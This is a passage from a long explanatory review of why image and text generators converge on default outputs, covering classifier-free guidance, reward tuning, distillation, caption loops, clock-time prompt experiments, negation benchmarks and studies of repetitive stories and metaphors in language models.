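A very small amount of guidance improved both the FID and the Inception Score. With more guidance, individual pictures became easier to recognise, but the set as a whole looked less and less like real photographs. Neither score measures variety directly. The FID also gets worse if the colours are wrong, and Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours at w = 4. The Inception Score hardly registers variety within a subject, since a thousand copies of one clear picture of a malamute would count as a thousand recognisable dogs. However, Ho and Salimans did see less variety in the sample pictures.

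*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured diversity more directly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. As guidance rose from 3.5 to 7.5, the generated pictures covered less of the range of real ones, a measure called recall. The Vendi score, a version of the effective number of outputs calculated from how similar they are to one another, also fell.

Guidance strength can vary from step to step. *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024) studies schedules that change w during sampling, and a developer can also switch guidance off for some steps by setting w to 1. The early steps largely fix the layout, and Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that structural variety was correlated with what happens in those steps. Leaving the early steps unguided should therefore preserve more compositions, but it also gives the prompt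 less influence over them.

Another variant, autoguidance, replaces the unprompted estimate with one from a weaker model that receives the prompt. In the ideal target, p(x) then becomes the weaker model's p(x | c). If both models give a pose a share of 70%, the pose stays at 70%, and guidance amplifies only what the better model does differently. Autoguidance should therefore do less to amplify conventions that both models have learned. However, Pfrommer and colleagues write that their analysis also covers autoguidance, so it may still make pictures cluster around a central one.

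### Tuning on ratings and rewards

Anyone who runs an open model can turn guidance off, but tuning changes the network itself. In the *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe how Krea, which develops image generators, trained its own model. After pretraining and an intermediate stage, they fine-tuned it on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic pictures. They then used preference training on pairs of pictures, followed by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors such as extra fingers.

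A reward model scores one picture at a time, so its scores don't reward variety across a set. Suppose it gives glossy pictures 0.9 and watercolours 0.8 when the prompt names no style. A generator that produces equal numbers of each averages 0.85, and every watercolour it replaces with a glossy picture raises the average. It scores highest by making every picture glossy, even though the difference in score is small and many people might prefer the watercolours. As with text, a KL penalty limits this shift.

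Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of optimising such a score. They started from the open generator FLUX.1-dev and used HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human choices between pictures. They tested the results with 3,200 prompts that asked for specific kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts, and light and colour. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are reinforcement learning methods that compare groups of pictures made for the same prompt, and SRPO is another tuning method.

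| Model | Reward score | Style coverage | Photographic variance | Accuracy on prompts about objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| Flow-GRPO with a second reward | 0.343 | 0.133 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.623 |

With a single reward, Flow-GRPO raised the reward score by 18% and cut style coverage by three quarters. Adding a second reward, a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the prompt, prevented much of this loss. SRPO kept most of the variety and increased style coverage, but its pictures scored lower on the reward than those of the untuned model. The loss of variety therefore depends on the reward and on how strongly the method optimizes for it, not only on the use of reinforcement learning.

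These figures measure how well the models can be steered more than what they produce by default, because the prompts explicitly asked for variety. Chen and colleagues show models producing nearly identical faces from descriptions of different people, and the usual polished look when asked for black-and-white pictures. The benchmark doesn't measure how much pictures from the same prompt vary when the prompt leaves the style open. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside their own tuning method, which scored best.

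The reward model HPS-v2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, it gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture for a prompt that asked for minimalism. When Chen and colleagues added "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy picture, the score fell.

Other rewards can have similar side effects. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of optimising a reward too far. The images may stop showing a recognisable subject, or they may all become alike. The paper's experiments include LAION's aesthetics predictor as a reward. If a developer also uses this predictor to filter training data, the preferences of the people whose ratings trained it affect both the data and the fine-tuning.

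### Developers on the "AI look"

Developers themselves have complained about the results. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announces a model made with Krea and promises that it will overcome the oversaturated "AI look". When it launched Krea 2, Krea (2026) wrote that most image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice". A summary of an earlier Krea post, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), lists overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions and uniformly bright pictures. It partly blames aesthetic scorers that favour soft focus, high brightness and portraits of women. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a similar complaint by Krea about LAION's predictor.

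Krea sells its models as an alternative to this look, so it benefits from describing competitors as uniform. Still, its complaint about smoothness matches what Chen and colleagues found in a reward model. Oversaturation is harder to attribute, since Ho and Salimans saw it in models with strong guidance and no preference tuning.

Some of Krea's countermeasures concern the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates and over-represented concepts, and used quality scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, because a scorer may count deliberate blur as a defect. They also excluded AI-generated pictures after finding that even a small proportion biased the model's output, which suggests that one generator's look can pass to the next through the training data.

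Variety can also disappear before the image model starts. Krea uses a language model to expand short prompts into detailed captions. Lee and colleagues warn that such a prompt expander can learn a single safe style if its training rewards only good pictures. They added a reward for visual differences among pictures made from the same prompt, and had to keep it active throughout training because the pictures quickly became more alike when they reduced its weight too far. When a user gets similar pictures, the cause may therefore be similar captions that the product doesn't display.

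### Distilling many steps into a few

Pfrommer and colleagues used 50 denoising steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 for FLUX.2 Klein. Because each step runs a large network at least once, developers often train a student model to produce a comparable picture in far fewer steps. The student may still produce realistic pictures for every prompt, but *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that different starting noise for the same prompt can give very similar results. This matters because users often generate several pictures from one prompt and choose among them.

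How much variety is lost depends on what the student has to imitate. *CrossDistill* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Trajectory-based distillation teaches the student to follow the teacher's path from a given noise to a picture, which preserves the range of results. Distribution matching requires only that the student's pictures as a group resemble the teacher's. It gives sharper pictures but can reduce variety, because common versions of the objective heavily penalise pictures the teacher is unlikely to produce but barely penalise the student for omitting a kind of picture the teacher does produce. CrossDistill uses trajectory-based distillation for the early, noisy part of the process and distribution matching for the rest. On video generators, its results varied more from one starting noise to another than those of distribution matching usually do.

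Gandikota and Bau let the original model take the first step or steps and handed the remaining ones to the distilled model. According to *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), this recovers variety that distillation had removed, and part of that loss comes from the distilled model fixing the image's structure too early.

Distillation can also make guidance permanent. Developers routinely train the student to reproduce guided pictures in a single run of the network, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the student then inherits any bias from guidance. Lee and colleagues distilled Krea 2's steps and guidance together. Setting w to 1 in such a student would not restore the unguided distribution.

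### Captioning and redrawing in a loop

An experiment published in the journal *Patterns* shows how small losses can accumulate. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, the generator drew a new picture from the description, and so on. One starting prompt, reproduced in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), was about someone alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

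The abstract, posted on a Hacker News site, reports 700 runs of 100 rounds each at seven temperature settings. All ended in generic pictures, which the researchers called "visual elevator music" and sorted into 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* adds that the pictures also converged with four other generators and four other describers, and with longer starting prompts. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later.

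No model in the loop was retrained, so the result is not an example of model collapse, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) introduces the study with the worry about AI systems that train on their own output. The result also doesn't measure the generator's ordinary default. Each description leaves out some of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with likely details. If an unusual detail had a 95% chance of surviving each round, only 0.6% of such details would remain after 100 rounds. A modest preference for lighthouses could therefore dominate the end of a long chain even if it were barely noticeable in a single picture. The design also can't separate the generator's contribution from the describer's, since either could have dropped the book.

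Hintze told Scimex that the convergence comes "to a large degree" from a bias in the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph. That may well be right, but the experiment compared finished systems without varying their training data.

### Data, sampler or tuning

The evidence is strongest for the sampler and tuning, because researchers can change either one without changing the model's original training data. Pfrommer and colleagues changed only the guidance strength, and Chen and colleagues compared one generator before and after tuning. In both cases the pictures became less varied. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on the training data.

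The effect of guidance depends on the data, so it does not show that the data matters less. In the worked example, guidance raises a pose from 70% to 93%, but only because the prompt and the pose were already associated. If the pose appeared half the time with or without the prompt, the same guidance would add nothing. The contributions of data and guidance multiply rather than add, so a split such as "60% data, 40% sampler" would have no clear meaning.

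The likely source also depends on the kind of convention. A reward model that scores whole pictures is unlikely to score 10:10 much differently from 2:35, so the position of the hands more probably comes from the training photographs, perhaps reinforced by guidance. Gloss and smooth skin fit the reward models' known biases better. A lighthouse in a storm could come from the photographs or the reward model, because people both photograph such scenes and rate them highly.

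For an open model, researchers could settle much of this by asking for a watch without naming a time and counting how often each time appears. They could use the same starting noise at several guidance strengths and repeat the test on the pretrained, tuned and distilled versions. Krea publishes a pretrained version of Krea 2, which it calls "diverse and highly malleable", and a faster version. Comparing only those two would mix the effects of tuning and distillation, so the test also needs the versions in between.

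Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because they usually can't set the guidance strength or obtain the pretrained version. They also may not know which rewards the developer used, whether the model is distilled, or even whether it is a diffusion model. If a closed generator draws every watch at 10:10, it might have learned this from photographs, or the system might be rewriting the prompt to ask for a luxury watch in a studio advertisement.

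## What happens when a prompt asks for an unconventional picture

A user who doesn't want a watch at 10:10 can ask for a different time. In October 2026, Cazzaniga tested how often this works on the 20 current models among the 52 in the clock study. The prompts asked for three identical clocks in a row, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in an order that changed from round to round. Each model drew wristwatches, wall clocks and alarm clocks three times in each of four conditions, which differed only in how the prompt specified the time:

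- It named no time.
- It gave the times in digits.
- It described each hand in words. For 2:35, it placed the short hand seven twelfths of the way between the numerals 2 and 3.
- It combined that description with a simple drawing of three dials at the right times.

Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read the clocks in every picture without being told which generator had made it or which times the prompt had asked for. They reported where each hand pointed, and a script compared the positions with the target. A clock passed if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 hours, and a picture passed only if all three clocks did. The two models classified 96% of the clocks the same way, and a third model or Cazzaniga decided the rest.

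The two readers could both be misreading other times as 10:10, since models that read clocks often default to that answer. Nobody has yet checked a sample of the dials on which they agreed. However, when the prompt included a drawing, they found the requested time on 83% of the dials, so they can read times other than 10:10.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | All three right in the replication |
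|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | – |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 54% |
| Hands in words | 30% | 18% | 50% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% | 81% |

Giving the time in digits moved most pictures off 10:10, but only a third were fully correct. All of the fully correct pictures came from nine models, and the other eleven produced none. Describing the hands in words gave no measurable improvement. Among the 18 models that accept a drawing, adding one raised the share of correct pictures by 37 percentage points over digits alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 45. Allowing for the choice of models widens the interval to between 21 and 54.

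Many of the clocks drawn from digits were only roughly right. When Cazzaniga halved the tolerances, the success rate fell from 34% to 19% with digits, but only from 75% to 69% with the drawing. With digits, models got 42% of wall clocks right but only 28% of wristwatches. This fits the idea that the default comes from watch advertising, although wristwatches may simply be harder to draw.

The replication used 12 of the same models on a second platform, with twice as many pictures per model. Its scores were higher because of the choice of models, since these 12 had already scored 52%, 45% and 80% on the first platform. The results are therefore repeatable, but may not extend to other models, times or prompt languages.

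The drawing supplied the angles of the hands, but some models also copied its flat, plain dials, which may be easier to draw or read than realistic ones. Cazzaniga suggests attaching the same dials without hands as a control.

### Default strength and steerability in the same models

Individual models differed far more than the averages suggest. The table gives seven of the 20, with nine pictures per model in each condition.

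| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time requested | Right from digits | Right from words | Right with a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 of 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

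GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Ideogram 4.5 have similarly weak defaults but are at opposite ends of the scale for following the request. Qwen Image 3.0 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 all draw 10:10 every time the prompt leaves the time open. When the prompt asks for another time, Qwen Image 3.0 Pro often draws it, but Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 kept every dial at 10:10, whether the prompt used digits or words.

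Across all 20 models, the correlation between how often a model draws dials at 10:10 and how often it draws the correct picture from digits is −0.24. Without the two GPT 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, it is +0.19. These figures are rough because there are so few pictures per model, but the strength of a model's default appears to be a poor predictor of how well a prompt can override it.

Within a single model, however, a default can still override the prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One leaves an attribute such as gender unspecified, one names the stereotypical option and one names the opposite. For "a mover helping with relocation", the open model Qwen-Image drew a man. When the prompt asked for a woman, the model still drew a man in every sampled picture.

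Dai and colleagues then grouped the scenes by how many of three pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype. When all three did, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests for the opposite. In these scenes, the stereotype appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite, compared with 2.8% in scenes without a default.

Requests for the opposite did not fail more often as the default grew stronger. They succeeded about 53% of the time in both groups of scenes with a default, and only about 38% of the time in scenes without one, where most of the failures showed neither option. Some attributes are hard to depict, so comparing the two requests within the same scenes is more informative than comparing success rates across different scenes. Dai and colleagues had selected scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to produce the stereotype,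 but they also found a growing gap between the two requests in Stable Diffusion 3, which they had not used for the selection.

### Wine glasses, rabbits and altered laws of nature

In another well-known case, image generators asked for a wine glass filled to the brim have often returned a normal serving. In *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a user blames the training data, reasoning that restaurants never fill a wine glass to the top, and recommends asking for a mug instead.

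The explanation is plausible, but the user did not test it. The wording could also be the cause, since a "full glass of wine" in everyday speech is a normal serving, and models may have learned that meaning from captions. It is hard to say when models began to draw full glasses, because nobody seems to have counted them as Cazzaniga counted clocks. Cazzaniga cites a July 2025 post about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to produce full glasses.

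ChatGPT-4o got better at drawing unusual body and object parts between November 2024 and July 2025. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave it 17 requests that it had already attempted in 2024. It had three tries at each, and Davis described what was wrong after each failed attempt. In 2024 it never succeeded on 11 of the 17. In the rerun, after OpenAI had given GPT-4o native image generation, it failed on only four of those 11.

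ChatGPT now drew a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge correctly on the first attempt, though both had been failures in 2024. When asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, it was still drawing both kinds of wings after three attempts. The other remaining failures had less to do with convention. ChatGPT eventually removed both wheels from a bicycle but drew the chain wrongly, and it could not draw a bicycle with both pedals in a workable position. These results come from a few attempts by one person, so they show which pictures had become possible but not how reliably the model drew them.

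*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,092 scenarios about science and society. Each scenario had an ordinary version and an altered one, in which the prompt changed a law, such as a law of physics, and stated what the result should look like. Two AI judges scored the pictures from 0 to 1. In Gemini 3 Pro's scores, the best open model fell from 0.83 on the ordinary versions to 0.48 on the altered ones, while Nano Banana Pro, a closed model from Google, fell from 0.93 to 0.76. All four closed models beat all ten open ones on the altered prompts.

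The judges may underrate the altered pictures. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found that models often describe what is typical rather than what is in the picture, such as two legs on a peacock that has three. When they gave Qwen3-VL 235B 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose by 27 points on pictures that break a convention but only 3 points on ordinary pictures. Lei and colleagues used the same model as one of their two judges, and both judges agreed less well with human raters on the altered prompts than overall. Judging errors could exaggerate the drop from ordinary to altered prompts, but they are unlikely to explain the closed models' lead, since the same judges scored both groups.

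### Leaving something out

A model can fail to exclude something even when it isn't falling back on a default. If it draws a red cup when the prompt asks for "a non-red cup", it has presumably picked up the colour from the prompt, since cups are not red by default.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of open models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the negation, such as a request for a red cup and a request for a cup that is not red. A picture passed only if it contained the object, so a model could not pass by leaving out the cup. On average, the models got 85.0% of the pictures right when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3% when it excluded one. If they had ignored the negation, at most 15% of the second group could have passed, because the scoring never counts the same cup as both red and not red. The negation therefore had some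 effect, but most of the pictures in the second group still failed.

The drop was 17 points when the prompt excluded a material, but less than 3 when it excluded two objects being near each other. The ranking of the models also changed with negation. FLUX.2-dev scored highest on prompts with a single positive statement (76.3%) but got 42.6% on prompts with a single negated one. Janus-Pro-7B scored about 55% on both, which was the highest score on negation.

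The newest test, *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), compared pictures from prompts with and without a negation, such as "a desk without a lamp" and its positive counterpart. The score is the difference in how strongly the negated object registers in the two pictures, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the negation made no difference. On the same 1,200 pairs of prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Midjourney v7, a closed model, did no better than the open ones on a smaller set of prompts.

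The scoring software exaggerates how bad these results are. When people judged pictures from two of the open models, they counted 6.2% of the pairs as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the software. But they still saw the excluded feature in 87% of the pictures that should have lacked it. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. The test did not include GPT 2.5 or Seedream 5 Pro, so it does not show whether models that can draw a clock showing a requested time can also leave out an object when asked.

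In the open models, Gautam and colleagues found that using an opposite, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", worked better than using "no" or "not". An opposite gives the model something to draw and appears in captions, which rarely contain explicit negation.

Many image tools offer a separate "negative prompt" for unwanted content. The sampler uses it in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. Entering "lamp" there steers the picture away from a lamp, so the model does not have to interpret the word "without". In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of such failures, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) caution that the lamp may still appear.

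None of these experiments included a prompt that didn't mention the feature, such as "a desk" or "a cup", so nobody can tell how often the unwanted lamp or colour would have appeared anyway. Elfatairy and colleagues propose such a control for future work.

### A mouse chasing a cat

The prompt "a mouse chasing a cat" puts familiar things in an unusual arrangement. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions with the roles in their usual and reversed order, using software to score from 0 to 100 how well the pictures matched each order. When the prompt used the usual order, DALL-E 3's pictures scored 88 for that order and 61 for the reverse. When the prompt used the reversed order, they scored 69 for that order and 85 for the usual one. The other four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, showed the same pattern.

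Rarity alone does not seem to explain why models fail to draw "a mouse chasing a cat", because they could draw "a mouse chasing a boy", which must be about as rare. Malakouti and Kovashka argue that models fail because so many pictures show cats chasing mice, whereas few show boys chasing mice. To test this, they fine-tuned the generator SDXL on intermediate scenes such as mice chasing boys and girls chasing cats. The score for the wrong order of roles fell from 80 to 66, but the score for the requested order rose only from 57 to 58. By this measure, the training weakened the default without making the requested scene much clearer. Human raters still preferred the fine-tuned model's images to SDXL's, by 69% to 22%.

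Earlier results also suggest that competition from the usual picture is only part of the explanation. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) compared how well pictures matched their prompts with how often each order appeared in the training data. When a prompt used the more common order, pictures matched it better the more examples of that order there were, and worse the more examples there were of the reverse. The researchers expected these effects to be stronger for the rarer order, where the model has to overcome a default, but they were weaker.

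*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) lists errors in SDXL's pictures. For a mouse chasing a cat, 12 pictures lacked one of the animals and 2 reversed the roles. For a cat chasing a mouse, 14 lacked an animal. SDXL's frequent failure to include both animals is a more basic problem than a preference for one order. DALL-E 3 did better with "a dog chasing a cat", drawing it correctly 21 times out of 30, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the cat was chasing the dog. All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier and may not apply to those of late 2026.

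### Where a request can get lost

A typical diffusion model handles a prompt in three stages. First, a text encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that should capture the token's meaning in context. During denoising, cross-attention then feeds these vectors into each region of the picture, giving more weight to the ones that match it. If the prompt gives times for several clocks, this should match the first time listed to the first clock, and the hour to that clock's short hand. Finally, the network has to draw the hands at the right angles. For 2:35, the short hand should be 77.5° clockwise from the top and the long hand at 210°, instead of the 305° and 60° of 10:10.

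In six pictures from Cazzaniga's pilot run, the model printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10. One picture from Seedream 4 has 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the clocks' date windows, with all the hands in the usual place. The digits reached the dials, so the encoder evidently preserved them, and at least this part of the request survived the first two stages. But printing "2:35" requires only copying the characters, and the encoder may never have connected them with a position of the hands. Six pictures out of 156 are also too few to show much about how the other failures arose.

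The only direct test of the encoder among these studies was inconclusive. Elfatairy and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its usual text encoder and with one that other researchers had trained to recognise negation. Accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, but the two versions used different guidance strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. Elfatairy and colleagues also point out that a better representation of "not red" helps only if the rest of the model can use it.

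Errors in the second stage should be recognisable, for example because a clock shows its neighbour's time or has its hands swapped. Both were uncommon in Cazzaniga's study. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 dials did not show the requested time. Of these, 4 showed another clock's time and 26 had their hands swapped. However, the second stage may have caused more than these 30 failures, because a clock may also stay at 10:10 if the requested time never influenced that part of the picture.

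The results with the drawing are the best evidence on the third stage. MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite got no pictures right from text and all nine right with the drawing, so they can draw the hands in unusual positions but fail to turn the words into angles. This fits the success of Güzelant and colleagues, who supplied the angles as numbers and left the text encoder unchanged. Krea 2 got nothing right even with the drawing, so it may be unable to draw the positions, or it may use attached images poorly.

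Describing the positions in words didn't help, which suggests that converting digits into positions isn't the only difficulty. However, phrases such as "seven twelfths of the way" are probably even rarer in captions than clock times. Cazzaniga thinks the models may have a strong prior for the usual position and only a weak connection between descriptions and geometry, but notes that the experiment cannot confirm this.

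Lei and colleagues tested three other explanations on the ten open models. One is that naming an object leads a model to draw its usual appearance. Replacing the names of key objects and attributes with descriptions raised every model's score on the altered scenarios, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Their figures give little support to their conclusion that diffusion models tie defaults to particular words, while unified models, which use one network for both text and images, tie them to concepts. Two of the four diffusion models, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, gained only 0.02, whereas Show-o2, a unified model, gained 0.06.

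A second explanation is that models cannot combine things that rarely appear together. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare ones, a fairly small loss. A third explanation is that models have trouble applying rules. On simple symbolic scenes, no model scored above 0.61 even under the ordinary rules. Changing the rules, such as by making gravity pull left, lowered most models' scores further but did not affect Qwen-Image's. Much of the failure on altered scenarios may therefore come from a general difficulty with rules rather than from a strong default.

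Reasoning before drawing seems to help. With Gemini as the judge, a version of the open model BAGEL that reasons first scored 0.42 on the altered scenarios, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary version. It also scored higher on the unaltered scenarios, 0.82 compared with 0.73, so the benefit was not limited to overcoming conventions.

### Is the architecture at fault?

Vatsa and colleagues argue that such failures reflect a fundamental flaw in today's image models. Attention blends information using continuous weights, but negation and counting require discrete distinctions. For example, a lamp is either present or absent, and a picture of six roses is wrong if the prompt asked for five. They conclude that scaling up current designs won't solve the problem and that models need new mechanisms for representation and reasoning.

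The clock results show that some image generators can follow exact instructions of this kind. Across the two platforms, the two GPT 2.5 models drew all three requested times correctly in all 54 pictures they made from prompts that gave the times in digits. If they failed on one picture in twenty, 54 correct pictures in a row would happen only about 6% of the time. The task also requires matching three different times to three positions, a kind of combination the survey describes as especially difficult. Seedream 5 Pro got all 27 of its pictures right even though it has a strong default of its own.

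A narrower claim about attention is harder to test this way because the platforms do not reveal how these systems work. A language model might plan the picture first, or the system might check its output and try again. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Güzelant and colleagues adapted, is a better test case because its design is public and it uses the kind of attention that the survey criticises. Their results show that such a network can draw the exact geometry when it receives the angles, but they do not show that it can learn to interpret "2:35".

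Vatsa and colleagues also argue that constraints interfere with one another, making models do worse on combined requests than their success on each part would predict. The results of Elfatairy and colleagues allow a rough check. HunyuanImage-2.1 satisfied 66.2% of prompts with one positive statement and 44.7% of those with one negated statement. If success on each statement were independent, it would satisfy prompts with two of each about 8.8% of the time, and it satisfied 8.4%. For FLUX.2-dev, the same calculation predicts 10.6%, but the model reached only 6.4%. These averages mix different kinds of statement, but they suggest that much of the drop on complex prompts comes from the error rates for individual statements compounding, with additional interference in some models.

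The claim has not yet been put to a comparable test for negation. In the November 2026 benchmark, which the survey's three authors helped write, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about three and a half times as high as the open models on identical prompts but was still far from perfect. Running that benchmark on GPT 2.5 and Seedream 5 Pro would show whether their success with clocks extends to prompts that ask them to leave something out.

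## Stock phrases, names and metaphors in language models

Some researchers who study defaults in text measure how similar whole answers are, while others count particular names, words and sentence patterns.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known measurement of whole answers comes from Jiang and colleagues. They wanted requests that people really make, so they took 37,426 short, harmless English requests to GPT-4 models from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classified about 26,000 of these as having many acceptable answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has six broad categories, such as brainstorming.

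For 100 of the queries, the researchers collected 50 answers from each model and compared the embeddings. The average similarity between answers from two different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers from a single model usually scored above 0.8. By this measure, switching to another model added only a little variety. Different models sometimes used the same wording, as in the shared iPhone-case slogan, and in another case two models gave identical answers.

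The study's best-known figure is a two-dimensional map of 25 models' metaphors about time. According to the first version of the paper, the metaphors "form just two primary clusters", time as a river and time as a weaver.

### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged that description. A map of this kind keeps only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and twelve topics, those two directions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation. Clustering methods that used the full embeddings found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, rather than two. The number depends heavily on the method, so it is a poor measure of how many ideas the models had.

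Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the metaphor in each answer and label what it compared time to. The model labeled their own 750 answers and another 2,150 answers, from 43 open models, that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

| Time is compared to | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
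| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In the original data, the weaver was not even the second most common image. A long tail of 144 different images followed the river, though one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of the labels. Without that model, 78 images remained.

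Many of the rarer images in the newer data also come from lists. Of the 750 answers, 132, mostly from five of the models, offered a choice of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in these answers. The effective number of images was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted and 1.9 among answers that gave just one. The models can therefore produce other images, but someone who asks for one metaphor will seldom see them.

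Language models' answers about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their other eleven topics, which included love, food and the Internet, before collecting any data. Each model's answers about time were more alike than its answers about any other topic. When the researchers pooled all the models' answers, time ranked third for similarity.

Their other main objection is that answers to one question share a topic, a format and a chatbot's tone, so many pairs pass the similarity threshold of 0.8 even when their ideas differ. At a threshold of 0.7, 54% to 61% of the pairs with different ideas pass, compared with 81% of all same-question pairs in one of the original study's experiments. Passing 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

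Several findings hold up despite the critique. The river dominates both sets of answers, and answers to the same question still exceed a similarity of 0.8 more often than the different-idea pairs do. The newer models had a mean similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, so they were not noticeably more varied by this measure. The study can't establish that the models are less varied than people, because it has no human answers to the same questions. Even identical answers need that comparison, since many people asked to complete "as busy as a" would also give the same answer.

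### What the revised paper says

Jiang and colleagues first concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the study had tried only one sampling method, and that simply rewording the prompt raised the measured variety. In a revised version posted on 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call training "another crucial component". They also describe the map as having "two visually prominent regions" instead of two primary clusters, and acknowledge that randomly paired answers are not a matched baseline.

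The similarity figures and the main conclusion remain. The abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect", and the limitations section still presents the "river/weaver" dichotomy as a clear pattern, although the labelled answers contradict it.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories are easier to check because they contain names and places that software can count. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five versions of the request "Write a story" to four small models, repeating each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The table gives the number of occurrences per million words.

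| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking | Novels, 2007–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

All four models often write about lighthouses, but they use different names. Gemini usually calls the keeper Elias, while GPT calls its main character Mara so often that the name makes up about one word in 93. Claude rarely uses either name, but it gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

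The comparison with novels exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a short story about a lighthouse keeper repeats "lighthouse" much more densely than a novel that has a lighthouse in it. Counting the stories that mention a lighthouse, instead of counting words, avoids this problem, and the gap is still very large. Among 272,600 human stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, 0.09% mention a lighthouse. However, those writers were responding to specific prompts, and nobody has asked a large group of people simply to "write a story".

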